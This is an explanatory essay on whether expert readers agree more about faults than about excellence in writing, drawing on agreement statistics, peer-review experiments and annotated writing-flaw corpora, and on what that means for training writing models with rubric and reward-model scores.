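# Expert agreement on flaws and on excellence in writing

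## What the claim says and the terms it needs

People who edit, teach or review writing often say that experienced readers agree about what is wrong with a text but disagree about what makes a good text great. Researchers can test this by giving the same texts to several experts separately and comparing what each one objects to and admires. The answer matters more now because AI developers have language models score stories and essays, and then train other models to write whatever scores well. If experts agree about faults but not about greatness, training a model on scores based on their judgment can teach it to avoid faults but may teach it little else.

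An invented paragraph shows where the disputes are likely to fall:

> Marta unlocked the shop at six and hangs her coat behind the door. Outside it was raining cats and dogs. Nobody had bought anything since March, but she dusted the tins every morning, the way other people look in on sleeping children.

"Hangs" is in the wrong tense, and nearly any editor would correct it. "Raining cats and dogs" is a cliché that most editors would cut, though one might keep it as something Marta would say. Readers can disagree about the last sentence without misreading it. One sees the sleeping children as the reason to keep reading, another finds them sentimental, and a third likes the image but thinks it reveals Marta's loneliness too early.

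*Let Me Clarify* (2026) sorts the reasons why readers disagree about a text, and its categories fit the example. Some qualities, such as tense, follow exact rules. For others, readers know what they are looking for but disagree about how much is enough. Disagreements about clichés are usually of this kind. Readers may also weigh the parts of a complex quality differently, or simply differ in taste, and the simile is open to both kinds of disagreement.

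The choice of example also favors the claim. If the example compared a debatable fault, such as a page that may or may not be overwritten, with a joke that makes everyone laugh, there would be more agreement about the joke. Only data can show whether experts really agree on faults.

### Three versions of the claim

The marking version of the claim concerns specific passages in a text, which researchers call spans. Two editors read the same story, and each underlines the spans that weaken it and the spans that improve it. On this version, the second editor is more likely to mark a span if the first marked it as flawed than if the first marked it as excellent, after correcting for chance overlap.

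The ranking version concerns whole texts, so experts don't have to point to particular sentences. Given twenty stories, they would agree more about which belong at the bottom than about which belong at the top.

Under the reasons version, experts' explanations agree more about flaws than about excellence. If two editors both reject one story and both accept another, their reasons for rejecting the first should be more alike than their reasons for accepting the second. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked expert and lay judges to justify their preferences between excerpts, and found that experts often reasoned alike and named the same trait as the deciding strength or weakness. This is some evidence that experts share reasons, but it covers both praise and criticism. To support the reasons version, a study has to measure agreement on each separately and find more agreement about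 flaws.

One of these versions can be true while another is false. Two editors may mark the same six clichés in a story, yet one ranks it last and the other ranks it first because the voice makes up for them. Or they may agree that a manuscript is the worst of the batch, one because of the dialogue and the other because nothing happens for forty pages. A prize jury may agree on a winner and then discover that no two members admired the same thing about it. That would be evidence against the ranking version and for the reasons version.

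### Flaws, excellence and experts

A flaw is a feature that makes a text worse in context, such as an error of language, a cliché, a padded or overwrought phrase, or a break in coherence. Context matters because a cliché may be exactly right in a tedious character's dialogue.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) built a list of flaws by having eight writers trained in creative writing edit 200 paragraphs by language models and name each problem in their own words. The writers came up with about fifty labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specificity and detail, awkward word choice, and tense inconsistency. Only some of these are errors in the strict sense. According to the entry for clichés, they can work when a writer uses them sparingly. One writer wanted "amplified"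 instead of "seemed to amplify", but described the longer phrase as "not technically wrong it's just inelegant".

Lack of specificity does not fit easily on the list of flaws, because the researchers merged labels such as "Deepening internality" and "Adding Voice" into that category. An editor who asks for more voice is asking for a merit that the text lacks. Some of what a study counts as agreement about flaws may therefore be agreement about missing excellence.

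Excellence distinguishes outstanding writing from writing that is merely competent and free of flaws. It is hard to define more precisely without taking sides. *What is Good?* (2026) surveys the traditional accounts and finds that they conflict, since rhetoric values clarity and literary criticism values complexity, and a text that gains in one may lose in the other.

Removing every flaw does not produce excellence, and an excellent text may keep a few flaws. The ancient critic known as Longinus preferred greatness with lapses to faultless mediocrity. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a model to score paragraphs by showing it machine-written drafts before and after professional editing. They judged that the model had not fully learned to reward better human writing, because the edited drafts were the best prose in its training data. They therefore added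 100 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, each with a score of 7.5. The researchers chose those scores themselves, so the revised model is weak evidence about how to grade excellence. The need for the extra examples is stronger evidence that excellence differs from the absence of flaws. They also concluded that their method, which improves text by removing its tics, leaves it far from expert quality.

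An expert is someone who judges or produces writing professionally: an editor, writing teacher, trained grader, critic, literary agent or published writer. Some of these people have more reason to agree than others. Graders learn to apply a common scale, and their employers want them to agree, while a critic who only repeats other reviews has little reason to publish. If graders agree about weak essays and critics disagree about great novels, that may be entirely because of their jobs, so a fair test needs the same people to judge both faults and merits.

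### Agreement and correctness

Judges can also share a mistake. The writer who objected to "seemed to amplify" said that many writing teachers had advised against the construction. All eight writers in that exercise came from MFA programmes, and readers with similar teachers will circle similar phrases whether or not the teachers were right. Consistency alone proves little, as Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, because a judge who gives every text the same label is perfectly consistent but provides no information about the texts.

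Language models can agree with each other and still disagree with experts. In a 2025 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave several models pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a machine, that experts had already judged. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 7.5% of the pairs and OpenAI's o1 on about 26%, while chance would give 50%. The two models must therefore have made the same choice, against the experts, on at least about two thirds of the pairs. Someone who checked only how often the two models agreed would have thought them fairly reliable.

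A further difficulty is that "correct" may have no clear meaning for writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and contrasts asking which is better with asking who the president of the United States is. A reader can look up the president, but the only basis for judging the poems is what readers think, and perhaps, as David Hume proposed, what good critics jointly think. Expert agreement is then the nearest thing to a standard, and when experts split over a text, there may be no right answer.

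### How a score trains a writing model

A model judge is a language model used to assess texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a model that takes an instruction and one or more texts and returns a score, a preference between two texts, or a ranking.

A reward model also scores texts, but it learns its standard from examples. Developers collect many pairs of texts in which a person has picked the better one, and train the model to give higher scores to the kind of text that people picked. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on training small models to write long stories, objects that this reduces writing quality to one number, and that the number becomes unreliable once the writing model's output drifts away from the texts the reward model was trained on.

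A rubric is a list of stated criteria against which a judge scores a text. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Any two readers will agree on whether an answer meets the criterion of containing exactly five artifacts, but they may disagree on whether it meets the criterion of using engaging language that stimulates curiosity. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest way to turn a rubric into a score, which is to take the share of criteria that the text passes, so eight passes out of ten give 0.8. *EvoRubrics* (2026) weights the criteria and allows negative weights, so a flaw such as a cliché can lower the score.

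Training on the score repeats a short loop. The writing model produces several texts for the same prompt, the judge scores each of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the higher-scored texts and less likely to write the others. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, the push on each text is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

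where $r_i$ is the text's score, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of texts for that prompt. As *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains, a text above the group's mean becomes more likely and a text below it less likely. If all the texts get the same score, every push is zero and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the scores then teach the model nothing.

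Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, applied this loop to 1,000-word stories by a small model, Qwen3-8B. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert and scored the stories out of 100. Training directly on its scores raised them by 39 points. When the small model acted as its own judge, the stronger model's scores rose by only 8% of the possible improvement and then fell, because training fitted the stories to the small model's standards, which matched the stronger model's only up to a point.

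Expert agreement determines which lessons remain after this process. Suppose two experts score four versions of Marta's paragraph, with and without the simile and the tense slip in every combination. Both deduct two points for the slip, but one adds two points for the simile and the other deducts two. The scores are invented, but the pushes follow from applying the formula to the average.

| Version | Expert who likes the simile | Expert who dislikes it | Average | Push |
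|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simile, correct tense | 8 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| No simile, correct tense | 6 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Simile, tense slip | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| No simile, tense slip | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The model learns to keep its tenses consistent but learns nothing about the simile. Both experts cared about the simile as much as the tense slip, but their opposed views of it cancelled out. If the first expert had scored alone, training would have favoured the simile as strongly as the correct tense, and the model would have learned one person's taste along with a rule of grammar. A model judge with consistent preferences resembles that lone expert. Lambert offers a similar rule of thumb, that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise but a lot of bias.

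The formula divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the differences between scores. Four texts that score 5.0, 5.0, 5.4 and 5.4 receive the same pushes as four that score 3, 3, 7 and 7. But experts are less likely to endorse small differences. In the 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which used scores from 1 to 10, a single expert preferred the higher-scored text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points. A model that already writes competently will produce many texts of similar quality, so much of its training could rest on distinctions that experts barely recognise.

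The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) require criteria that a judge can apply consistently, with a clear pass or fail, and warn against vague words such as "good". These instructions are sensible, but they mean that a quality judges cannot agree on tends to be dropped before training starts, however much readers value it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated that stated criteria can capture 85% or more of people's shared preferences in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in a group that includes creative writing. Their data mix editors' choices with readers' votes, so the lower range describes a wider public than experts alone.

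## Measuring agreement, and how a false asymmetry can appear

Suppose two editors sort the same manuscripts into good and bad. When one calls a manuscript bad, the other agrees 80% of the time, but when one calls it good, the other agrees only 20% of the time. Two people who hadn't read the manuscripts could produce the same figures if each labelled 80% of them bad at random, so the figures are weak evidence that experts agree about faults and differ over merits. Chance agreement of this kind largely explains the best-known evidence for such an asymmetry, which comes from scientific peer review.

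### Correcting for chance

When two judges give each text one of two verdicts, four counts hold all the information:

| | Second judge: good | Second judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge: good** | a | b |
| **First judge: bad** | c | d |

The judges agree on a + d texts. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa, the most common measure, removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

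Here $P_o$ is the share of texts on which the judges agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of good and bad verdicts but assigned them at random. The result is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement, so it can be used with missing verdicts and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Gwet's AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one verdict dominates. Free-marginal kappa assumes that a judge marking at random would use every verdict equally often, so with two verdicts its $P_e$ is always 0.5. Studies of creative writing report different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

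None of these coefficients separates agreement on "good" from agreement on "bad". Specific agreement does:

$$\text{good} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{bad} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

Roughly, it answers the question: when one judge calls a text bad, how often does the other?

### The base-rate trap

Suppose two readers each reject 80 of the same 100 texts, chosen independently at random. On average both reject 64, both accept 4, and they split over the other 32, so they agree on 68%. Specific agreement is 128/160, or 0.80, on rejection and 8/40, or 0.20, on acceptance. Kappa is 0, because 68% is the agreement expected by chance. The gap between 0.80 and 0.20 reflects only how often the readers reject texts.

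The other coefficients are higher for these two readers, with a free-marginal kappa of 0.36 and an AC1 of 0.53, even though neither reader has read any of the writing.

Kappa has the opposite weakness. If two judges agree that 90 texts out of 100 are bad and disagree on the other ten, with each judge calling five of them bad, kappa is slightly below zero. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* compares the two measures and finds that kappa becomes misleading once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of the total, while AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. Whether AC1 is the better choice depends on why the judges say "bad" so often. Kappa is too low if the texts really are bad, and AC1 is too high if the judges are merely harsh. A reader who has the four counts can at least see that the verdicts are lopsided.

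### Range restriction and pooling

For numerical scores, researchers usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts and not from differences between judges:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{quality}}}{V_{\text{quality}} + V_{\text{judge}}}$$

If judges' personal differences contribute a variance of 2, their reliability on a mixed pile of manuscripts with a quality variance of 4 is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. On a prize shortlist with a quality variance of 0.5, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 0.20. Reliability falls because the shortlisted texts are closer together in quality, even though the judges are just as precise.

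Range restriction of this kind can easily be mistaken for a real difference in how well experts agree on flaws and on excellence. Bad manuscripts vary widely in quality, while the good ones that reach a jury have already passed several rounds of selection. A study that compares agreement across a slush pile with agreement across a shortlist will therefore find less agreement on the shortlist, even if experts judge merit as consistently as they judge faults. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, raised the same concern about a mock review of top-quality grant proposals in which reviewers' reliability was zero. They used complete sets of real applications to show why a reliability estimate based only on the top applications can mislead.

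Pooling pushes the numbers the other way. If any two judges' scores correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

so ten judges who correlate at 0.35 give a panel reliability of about 0.84. Individual journal referees are at roughly that starting level. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34, with a mean kappa of 0.17. A second panel of ten would give nearly the same averages as the first, though any two of its members would often disagree. Comparing a panel's verdict on faults with one critic's verdict on greatness would therefore create an asymmetry out of nothing.

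### Do referees agree more on rejection?

Researchers have argued about this asymmetry longest in the context of peer review. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, first published in 1991 with commentaries by other researchers, compared pairs of independent verdicts on papers at four journals and on grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation. For the grants, each verdict was the average rating from a group of referees. The columns of random figures below follow from how often the referees were favorable.

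| | Agreement on accepting | Agreement on rejecting | Random, accepting | Random, rejecting | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 44% | 70% | 35% | 65% | 0.14 |
| Unnamed medical journal | 50% | 76% | 33% | 67% | 0.26 |
| *Developmental Review* | 52% | 74% | 35% | 65% | 0.27 |
| *American Psychologist* | 66% | 78% | 39% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Grant proposals | 54% | 76% | 35% | 65% | 0.32 |

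Cicchetti concluded that referees agree substantially more on what to reject than on what to accept. The first two columns show this in every row.

Two of the commentators objected that the random columns show the asymmetry too. Gerald Wasserman, a psychologist at Purdue University, imagined grant referees who never read the proposals. Each has a bucket with 52 white balls for yes and 98 black balls for no, and draws one for every proposal. They agree on 35% of acceptances and 65% of rejections, a gap of 30 points. The real referees' gap was 22 points, so reading the proposals had narrowed the asymmetry. Wasserman also counted proposals instead of percentages, and found that the real referees had ten more joint acceptances and ten more joint rejections than the imagined ones.

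Marilyn Demorest, of the University of Maryland, showed that the second result was no coincidence. Let each judge call a share $p$ of the texts good and a share $q = 1 - p$ bad, and let $s$ be the share on which they split. Specific agreement on "good" is then $1 - s/2p$, and chance alone would give $p$. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

$$\kappa_{\text{good}} = \frac{(1 - s/2p) - p}{1 - p} = 1 - \frac{s}{2pq}$$

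Swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change kappa, so "bad" has the same kappa as "good". For the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, both are 0.14. When one referee says accept and the other says reject, they disagree about both acceptance and rejection, and the two rates of agreement are always equal after correcting for chance.

Sorting texts into only good and bad therefore cannot show whether experts agree more on flaws than on excellence after correcting for chance. Judges need a middle category, or separate questions about faults and merits. For example, if editors underline flawed spans in red and admired spans in green, researchers can tabulate agreement separately for each color.

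Cicchetti conceded that the two critics were right about two-way verdicts but pointed out that the equality disappears with three or more. The *American Psychologist* had used five. Corrected for chance, agreement was nearly the same for "accept as is" (0.51) and outright rejection (0.52). It was lowest for "accept with minor revisions", at 0.21, and highest, at 0.62, for papers that referees rejected but wanted to see again. Cicchetti answered that a useful verdict needs at least 70% raw agreement as well as a corrected figure of 0.40, and that only outright rejection met both criteria. But raw agreement depends partly on how often referees use each verdict. They used "reject" half the time and "accept as is" a tenth of the time, so a referee choosing at random at those rates would match 50% of another referee's rejections but only 10% of their "accept as is" verdicts.

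Cicchetti's better evidence came from the medical journal, where referees chose among six recommendations for 866 papers. Corrected agreement was 0.44 for "reject" and between 0.27 and 0.33 for the three grades of acceptance. The base-rate objection does not account for that difference. But these data come from one journal, and agreement was lowest for two verdicts short of outright rejection, at 0.12 for inviting a resubmission and 0.08 for sending the author to a specialty journal.

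### Where the asymmetry reverses

Cicchetti expected the pattern to hold in general, loosely defined fields and to reverse in focused ones, where referees share more standards. For physics this was a prediction, because Cicchetti had acceptance rates from *Physical Review*, which accepted 75% of 5,264 manuscripts in 1986, but no pairs of referees' verdicts on the same manuscripts. A follow-up, *Peer review* (1996), reported a measured reversal at a major chemistry journal that accepted over 70% of submissions, where referees agreed significantly more on acceptance than on rejection.

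Shared standards might explain that, but so would a high proportion of favorable verdicts. When most verdicts are favorable, referees who decide at random agree more on acceptance than on rejection, as Demorest pointed out in 1991. The medical journal *Thorax* provides a useful test because favorable and unfavorable verdicts were equally common there. Cicchetti quotes figures for 282 of its papers: both referees wanted to accept 38%, both wanted to reject 38%, and they split over 24%. Specific agreement was 0.76 for both acceptance and rejection. The sources also conflict on whether the field matters at all. According to the magazine *Discover*, the meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues found that the subject made no difference to how well referees agreed.

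Adding hopeless submissions can widen the gap too. The editor of the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* had rejected 333 papers without sending them to referees. Cicchetti recalculated agreement with these papers included, assuming that a second reader would also have rejected them all and leaving the referees' verdicts on the other papers unchanged. Agreement on rejection rose from 73% to 82%, agreement on acceptance stayed at 51%, and kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.34.

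A more direct approach is to ask referees about particular qualities. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, compared the first two referees' scores for theoretical papers at *SciPost Physics*, a journal that publishes its reviews. Lack of rigor is a flaw and originality is a merit, so if the claim is true, referees should agree much more on rigor, especially in theoretical physics, where they can often follow the whole argument and check the mathematics. The reliabilities were 0.40 for rigor, 0.39 for significance and 0.36 for originality.

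An older experiment by Michael Mahoney counts more strongly against the claim that experts agree more about flaws than about excellence. Mahoney sent 75 referees manuscripts with identical introductions and methods but different results. As Cicchetti recounts, the referees expected reliabilities of around 0.7 on every criterion, but their reliability on the quality of the methods was 0.03. Because the methods were the same in every manuscript, there was almost no real variation for referees to agree about, and this range restriction may account for much of the low figure. Cicchetti also cites heart-association grants on which reviewers agreed most about the applications with the best grades and least about those with the worst. This is the reverse of the claim, though scores near the end of a scale have less room to differ.

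### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as the conference's chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

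Specific agreement was 0.51 on acceptance and 0.82 on rejection, and kappa was 0.33. As with Cicchetti's numbers, the first two differ because each committee rejected most papers, about three in four.

Cortes and Lawrence also modeled about 6,000 individual scores. They divided each score into a part common to all the reviewers of a paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. After removing leniency, they found a variance of 1.28 for the common part and 1.27 for the personal part, so personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance. They regarded this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. However, averages of three such reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 according to the pooling formula. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same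 committee influenced one another, so the model's common part included some opinions shared only within a committee. In that case, personal opinion accounts for more than half.

Their conclusion, that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers", is close to the claim itself. They based it on citations, which test whether reviewers were right, not whether they agreed. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05), while among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more. Range restriction probably also weakened the first correlation, since the accepted papers came from the top quarter and their scores had less room to vary.

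A larger repeat in 2021 comes closer to a fair test, because its committees also chose which accepted papers to highlight as talks. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analyzed 882 papers with two committees each. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 35% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. This gives a kappa of 0.35, meaning 35% less disagreement than chance. Kappa stayed at 0.35 when the researchers lowered the bar to accept about a third of the papers, and fell to 0.25 when they raised it to accept 16%. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists, for a kappa of 0.08.

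Correcting for chance doesn't remove this decline, but part of it occurs because the verdict is rare. If two judges' scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, kappa is 0.33 when each picks the better half of the texts and about 0.20 when each picks the best 5%. It is also about 0.20 when each picks the worst 5%. A fair test would compare the committees' top 3% with their bottom 3%.

The 2021 committees' final scores correlated at 0.59, which on the same assumption predicts about seven shared highlights instead of three. Some loss of agreement at the top may therefore be real, but the evidence for it is a difference of about four papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the people choosing highlights also considered factors such as interest to a broad audience.

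In the same experiment, reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical problems, which they rarely did. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, and again only three were on both lists, which makes kappa about 0.11. Agreement on this kind of fault was hardly better than agreement on which papers deserved an oral presentation.

### How far peer review resembles judging prose

Referees and literary editors both judge whole texts with no correct answer to check against, and both reject far more than they accept. Base rates are therefore more misleading in publishing than in most of science. If two editors at a magazine each turned down 98% of submissions at random, their specific agreement would be 0.98 on rejection and 0.02 on acceptance, and they might well conclude that everyone recognizes bad writing.

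The analogy is loose in other respects. A referee who finds an invalid proof can usually settle the matter by showing it to the other referee. Prose has few faults of that kind beyond errors of language, so agreement about faults should be easier to reach in science. The small difference in physics between agreement on rigor and agreement on originality therefore counts against the claim. However, a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions often rejects sound papers only because others were better. Such rejections bear much more on the ranking version of the claim than on the marking version.

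Journal editors also choose their referees, sometimes to get opposing views. Henry Roediger, who had edited a psychology journal for five years, would typically send a paper supporting one theory to an adherent of that theory and an adherent of a rival. Both referees usually opposed the paper if it had a fatal flaw, but they disagreed about it if it was sound. That would produce a real asymmetry, but it would come from the editor's choice of referees and might vanish if both supported the same theory. Researchers studying prose can avoid this problem by choosing experts without regard to their likely opinions of the texts.

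## How far experts agree on flaws

An editor who objects to a phrase and then turns down the story has found a flaw, named it, decided how much it matters, and judged the whole story bad. Two editors can agree on any one of these judgments and disagree on the next. Published figures for agreement on flaws range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, partly because researchers have measured different judgments. Experts tend to agree more on where a text goes wrong than on whether the text as a whole is bad.

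One phrase from the paragraphs that Chakrabarty and colleagues gave to writers illustrates the problem. The narrator, a patient, describes "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Three writers edited the paragraph separately:

| Writer | Marked words | Category | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | the whole phrase | Cliché | "The numbers stared back" |
| High-school teacher | the phrase without "the numbers" | Cliché | "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height" |
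| Director | the whole phrase | Unnecessary exposition | deleted |

All three objected to the simile, but they put it in two categories and each corrected it differently. The high-school teacher replaced it with another figure of speech, which a strict editor might also mark. In the same paragraph, the teacher cut "unsettling sense of mystery that gnawed at me" as purple prose, the high-school teacher called it a cliché and rewrote it, and the director left it alone.

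### Finding a flaw

The paragraph comes from the LAMP corpus. To build it, Chakrabarty and colleagues had 18 writers with creative-writing training edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, averaging about 205 words each. The writers marked any span they thought needed work, rewrote or deleted it, and assigned it to one of seven categories of flaw. They made 8,035 edits. Most paragraphs had a single editor, so the evidence about agreement comes from 50 paragraphs that the same three writers each edited.

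On average, a second writer also marked 57% of the text that the first had marked. The best language models reached 46% overlap with a writer's marks. Some of the overlap between writers is due to chance. If one reader marks a share $a$ of a text at random and another marks a share $b$, both mark $ab$ of it, so their overlap as a share of the first reader's marks is $ab/a = b$. For example, two readers who each mark 40% of a text at random overlap by about 40%.

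How far 0.57 exceeds chance depends on how long the marked spans were. The three writers made 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. If their spans averaged nine words, they marked about 41%, 26% and 28% of the text, and random marking would give an overlap of about 0.32. If the spans averaged 13 words, random marking would give 0.46, and most of the apparent agreement would be due to chance. The differences in how much the writers edited also limited the possible overlap. With spans of equal length, the writer who made 9.4 edits could share at most 64% of them with the writer who made 6.0.

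Copy-editors seem at first to agree more. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied "slop", a popular term for low-quality text that seems machine-made. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and computing to define it, and sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault. Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then marked those faults in news articles and in answers to search queries. On the 45 articles and ten answers that all three read, the overlap was 0.80 for one pair of editors and 0.64 and 0.67 for the other two pairs. For example, all three marked an article that told readers twice to look for a "secret code" near the sell-by date.

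But text that nobody marked may have raised these figures a lot. The published algorithm gives a text that neither editor marked an overlap of 1.0, and the researchers applied it to articles paragraph by paragraph. If one editor marked something in five paragraphs of a 20-paragraph article and another in three, chosen at random, neither would mark anything in about 64% of the paragraphs on average. Those paragraphs alone would bring the overlap to 0.64. The actual editors marked only about 14%, 6% and 25% of a typical article, estimated by multiplying their number of spans by the average length. The two who marked least were the pair with the overlap of 0.80.

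Experts reliably find gross faults. For *Modeling Student Evaluations of Writing and Authors* (2020), Roscoe, Wilson and colleagues wrote four clean essays and made three damaged versions of each. One version had spelling, punctuation and agreement errors in every paragraph. Another lacked a thesis statement and had off-topic examples and contradictory evidence. The third had both sets of faults. Four expert raters sorted the 16 essays by type and got 61 of 64 verdicts right (95.3%), with all three mistakes made by one rater. Their agreement was equivalent to a kappa of roughly 0.87. Some of the students who rated the same essays missed the damaged arguments and scored those essays as highly as the clean ones.

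Experts miss errors too when they aren't looking for them. In a 1981 essay, Joseph Williams described how Jacques Barzun gave a rule about when not to use "which" and broke it less than a page later. Language Log's *The phenomenology of error* quotes Williams's list of those who missed it, including Barzun, the copy editor, the proofreader and apparently the reading public. Williams had also planted errors in the essay itself. Several of the blog's readers reported noticing only one, and another asked whether they had really missed "most obviousest". One commenter argued that Barzun's sentence didn't break the rule.

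Otte (1991), in *Computer-Adjusted Errors and Expectations*, points out that teachers read professional prose without seeing its errors and then scrutinize their students' papers. Any study that has experts mark flaws puts them in the frame of mind of a teacher reading student papers, so its results describe people who are looking for faults. The same people might agree less about a story they had picked up for pleasure.

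### Naming the flaw

Writers who agree that a phrase is bad often classify it differently. When Chakrabarty and colleagues required the category to match as well as the words, the overlap fell from 0.57 to 0.23. So when two writers marked the same text, they gave it the same label about 40% of the time. Awkward wording made up 28% of all edits in the corpus, poor sentence structure 20%, unnecessary exposition 18% and clichés 17%, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match about 19% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement on the label is roughly 0.25.

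Part of this disagreement is harmless, since each writer had to choose one label even when a flaw fit two. The riddle simile, for example, can be both a cliché and unnecessary exposition, because a cliché often spells out something that readers could have guessed. The list of labels seems to have been complete, as the writers chose "Other" for only ten of the 8,035 edits.

The copy-editors in the slop study could attach several labels to a span. They also faced an easier test of agreement, because two editors only had to use the same label somewhere in the same text. Kappa was still low for most pairs:

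| Fault | Editors 1 and 2 | Editors 1 and 3 | Editors 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (many words, little information) | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Relevance | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Factual errors | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Bias | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Structure (repetition and formula) | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Tone | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

Most of the agreement is between the first two editors. The third marked about ten spans per text, while the others marked about five and three. Shaib and colleagues attribute this difference to editing style. On factual errors, the first two editors had an agreement score of 0.51, but neither agreed with the third beyond chance, even though factual errors ought to be among the easiest faults to agree on.

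Shaib and colleagues trust AC1 more than kappa, because the editors used the labels at such different rates. For news articles, the AC1 for all three editors was 0.76 for factual errors, 0.67 for bias and 0.51 for structure, which they regard as dependable. The corresponding kappas were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.11. The two measures also differ widely for density, where the first two editors have an AC1 of 0.94 but a kappa of 0.37 across all 55 texts. The high AC1 comes almost entirely from agreement that the fault was absent. The published figures imply that both editors used this label on just one text, that one editor used it alone on three more, and that neither used it on the other 51.

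Experts can name flaws almost identically when they have narrower questions and more preparation. In *DECOR*, Zhang, Diaz and colleagues (2024) had two professors of English as a foreign language judge learners' essays one sentence at a time. The professors decided whether each sentence followed coherently from everything before it and, if it didn't, ticked one or more of seven reasons. For example, a memory of volunteering at a retirement home counts as tangential if it comes right after a claim that young people tend not to help their communities.

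The two professors judged 72 sentences, with a kappa of 0.83 for whether a sentence was incoherent and an average of 0.90 for the reasons. One judged 35 sentences incoherent and the other 39, about half each, so an imbalance between the two verdicts didn't distort the result. Agreement on particular reasons ranged from 0.74 for unclear references to 1.00 for contradictions and for completely irrelevant sentences. Some of the perfect scores may rest on very few cases, since contradictions were rare in the essays.

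The professors had worked out some of this agreement in advance. Over three sessions they labeled 109 other sentences together, while the researchers refined the guidelines and added examples of errors that came up. In these sessions they could settle questions such as how far a sentence may stray before it counts as tangential. The task also left less room for disagreement. The professors always labeled a single sentence, so they didn't have to search for faults or decide where a fault began and ended, and a program had already corrected the grammar.

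The copy-editors in the slop study also went through three rounds of discussion, yet their kappas for coherence were still 0.25, 0.08 and 0.01. Training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the professors' agreement of 0.83. The narrow task probably explains much of it, although incoherence may also be easier to see in learners' essays than in news articles. Two experts can evidently learn to apply the same definition of incoherence, but the 0.83 is weak evidence about what they would have marked without the training sessions.

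The shared standard also may not have lasted. After the test, the professors divided the main set of 1,352 sentences between them and judged a third of it incoherent, compared with about half of the test sentences. Because each professor worked alone on a separate portion, no one can tell whether the test essays were worse or the professors became more lenient.

### Weighing the flaw

After editing a paragraph, the LAMP writers scored the original from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. These two mostly read different paragraphs, but they edited 123 and 67 of them from the same pool, so chance differences in paragraph quality are unlikely to explain the five-point gap.

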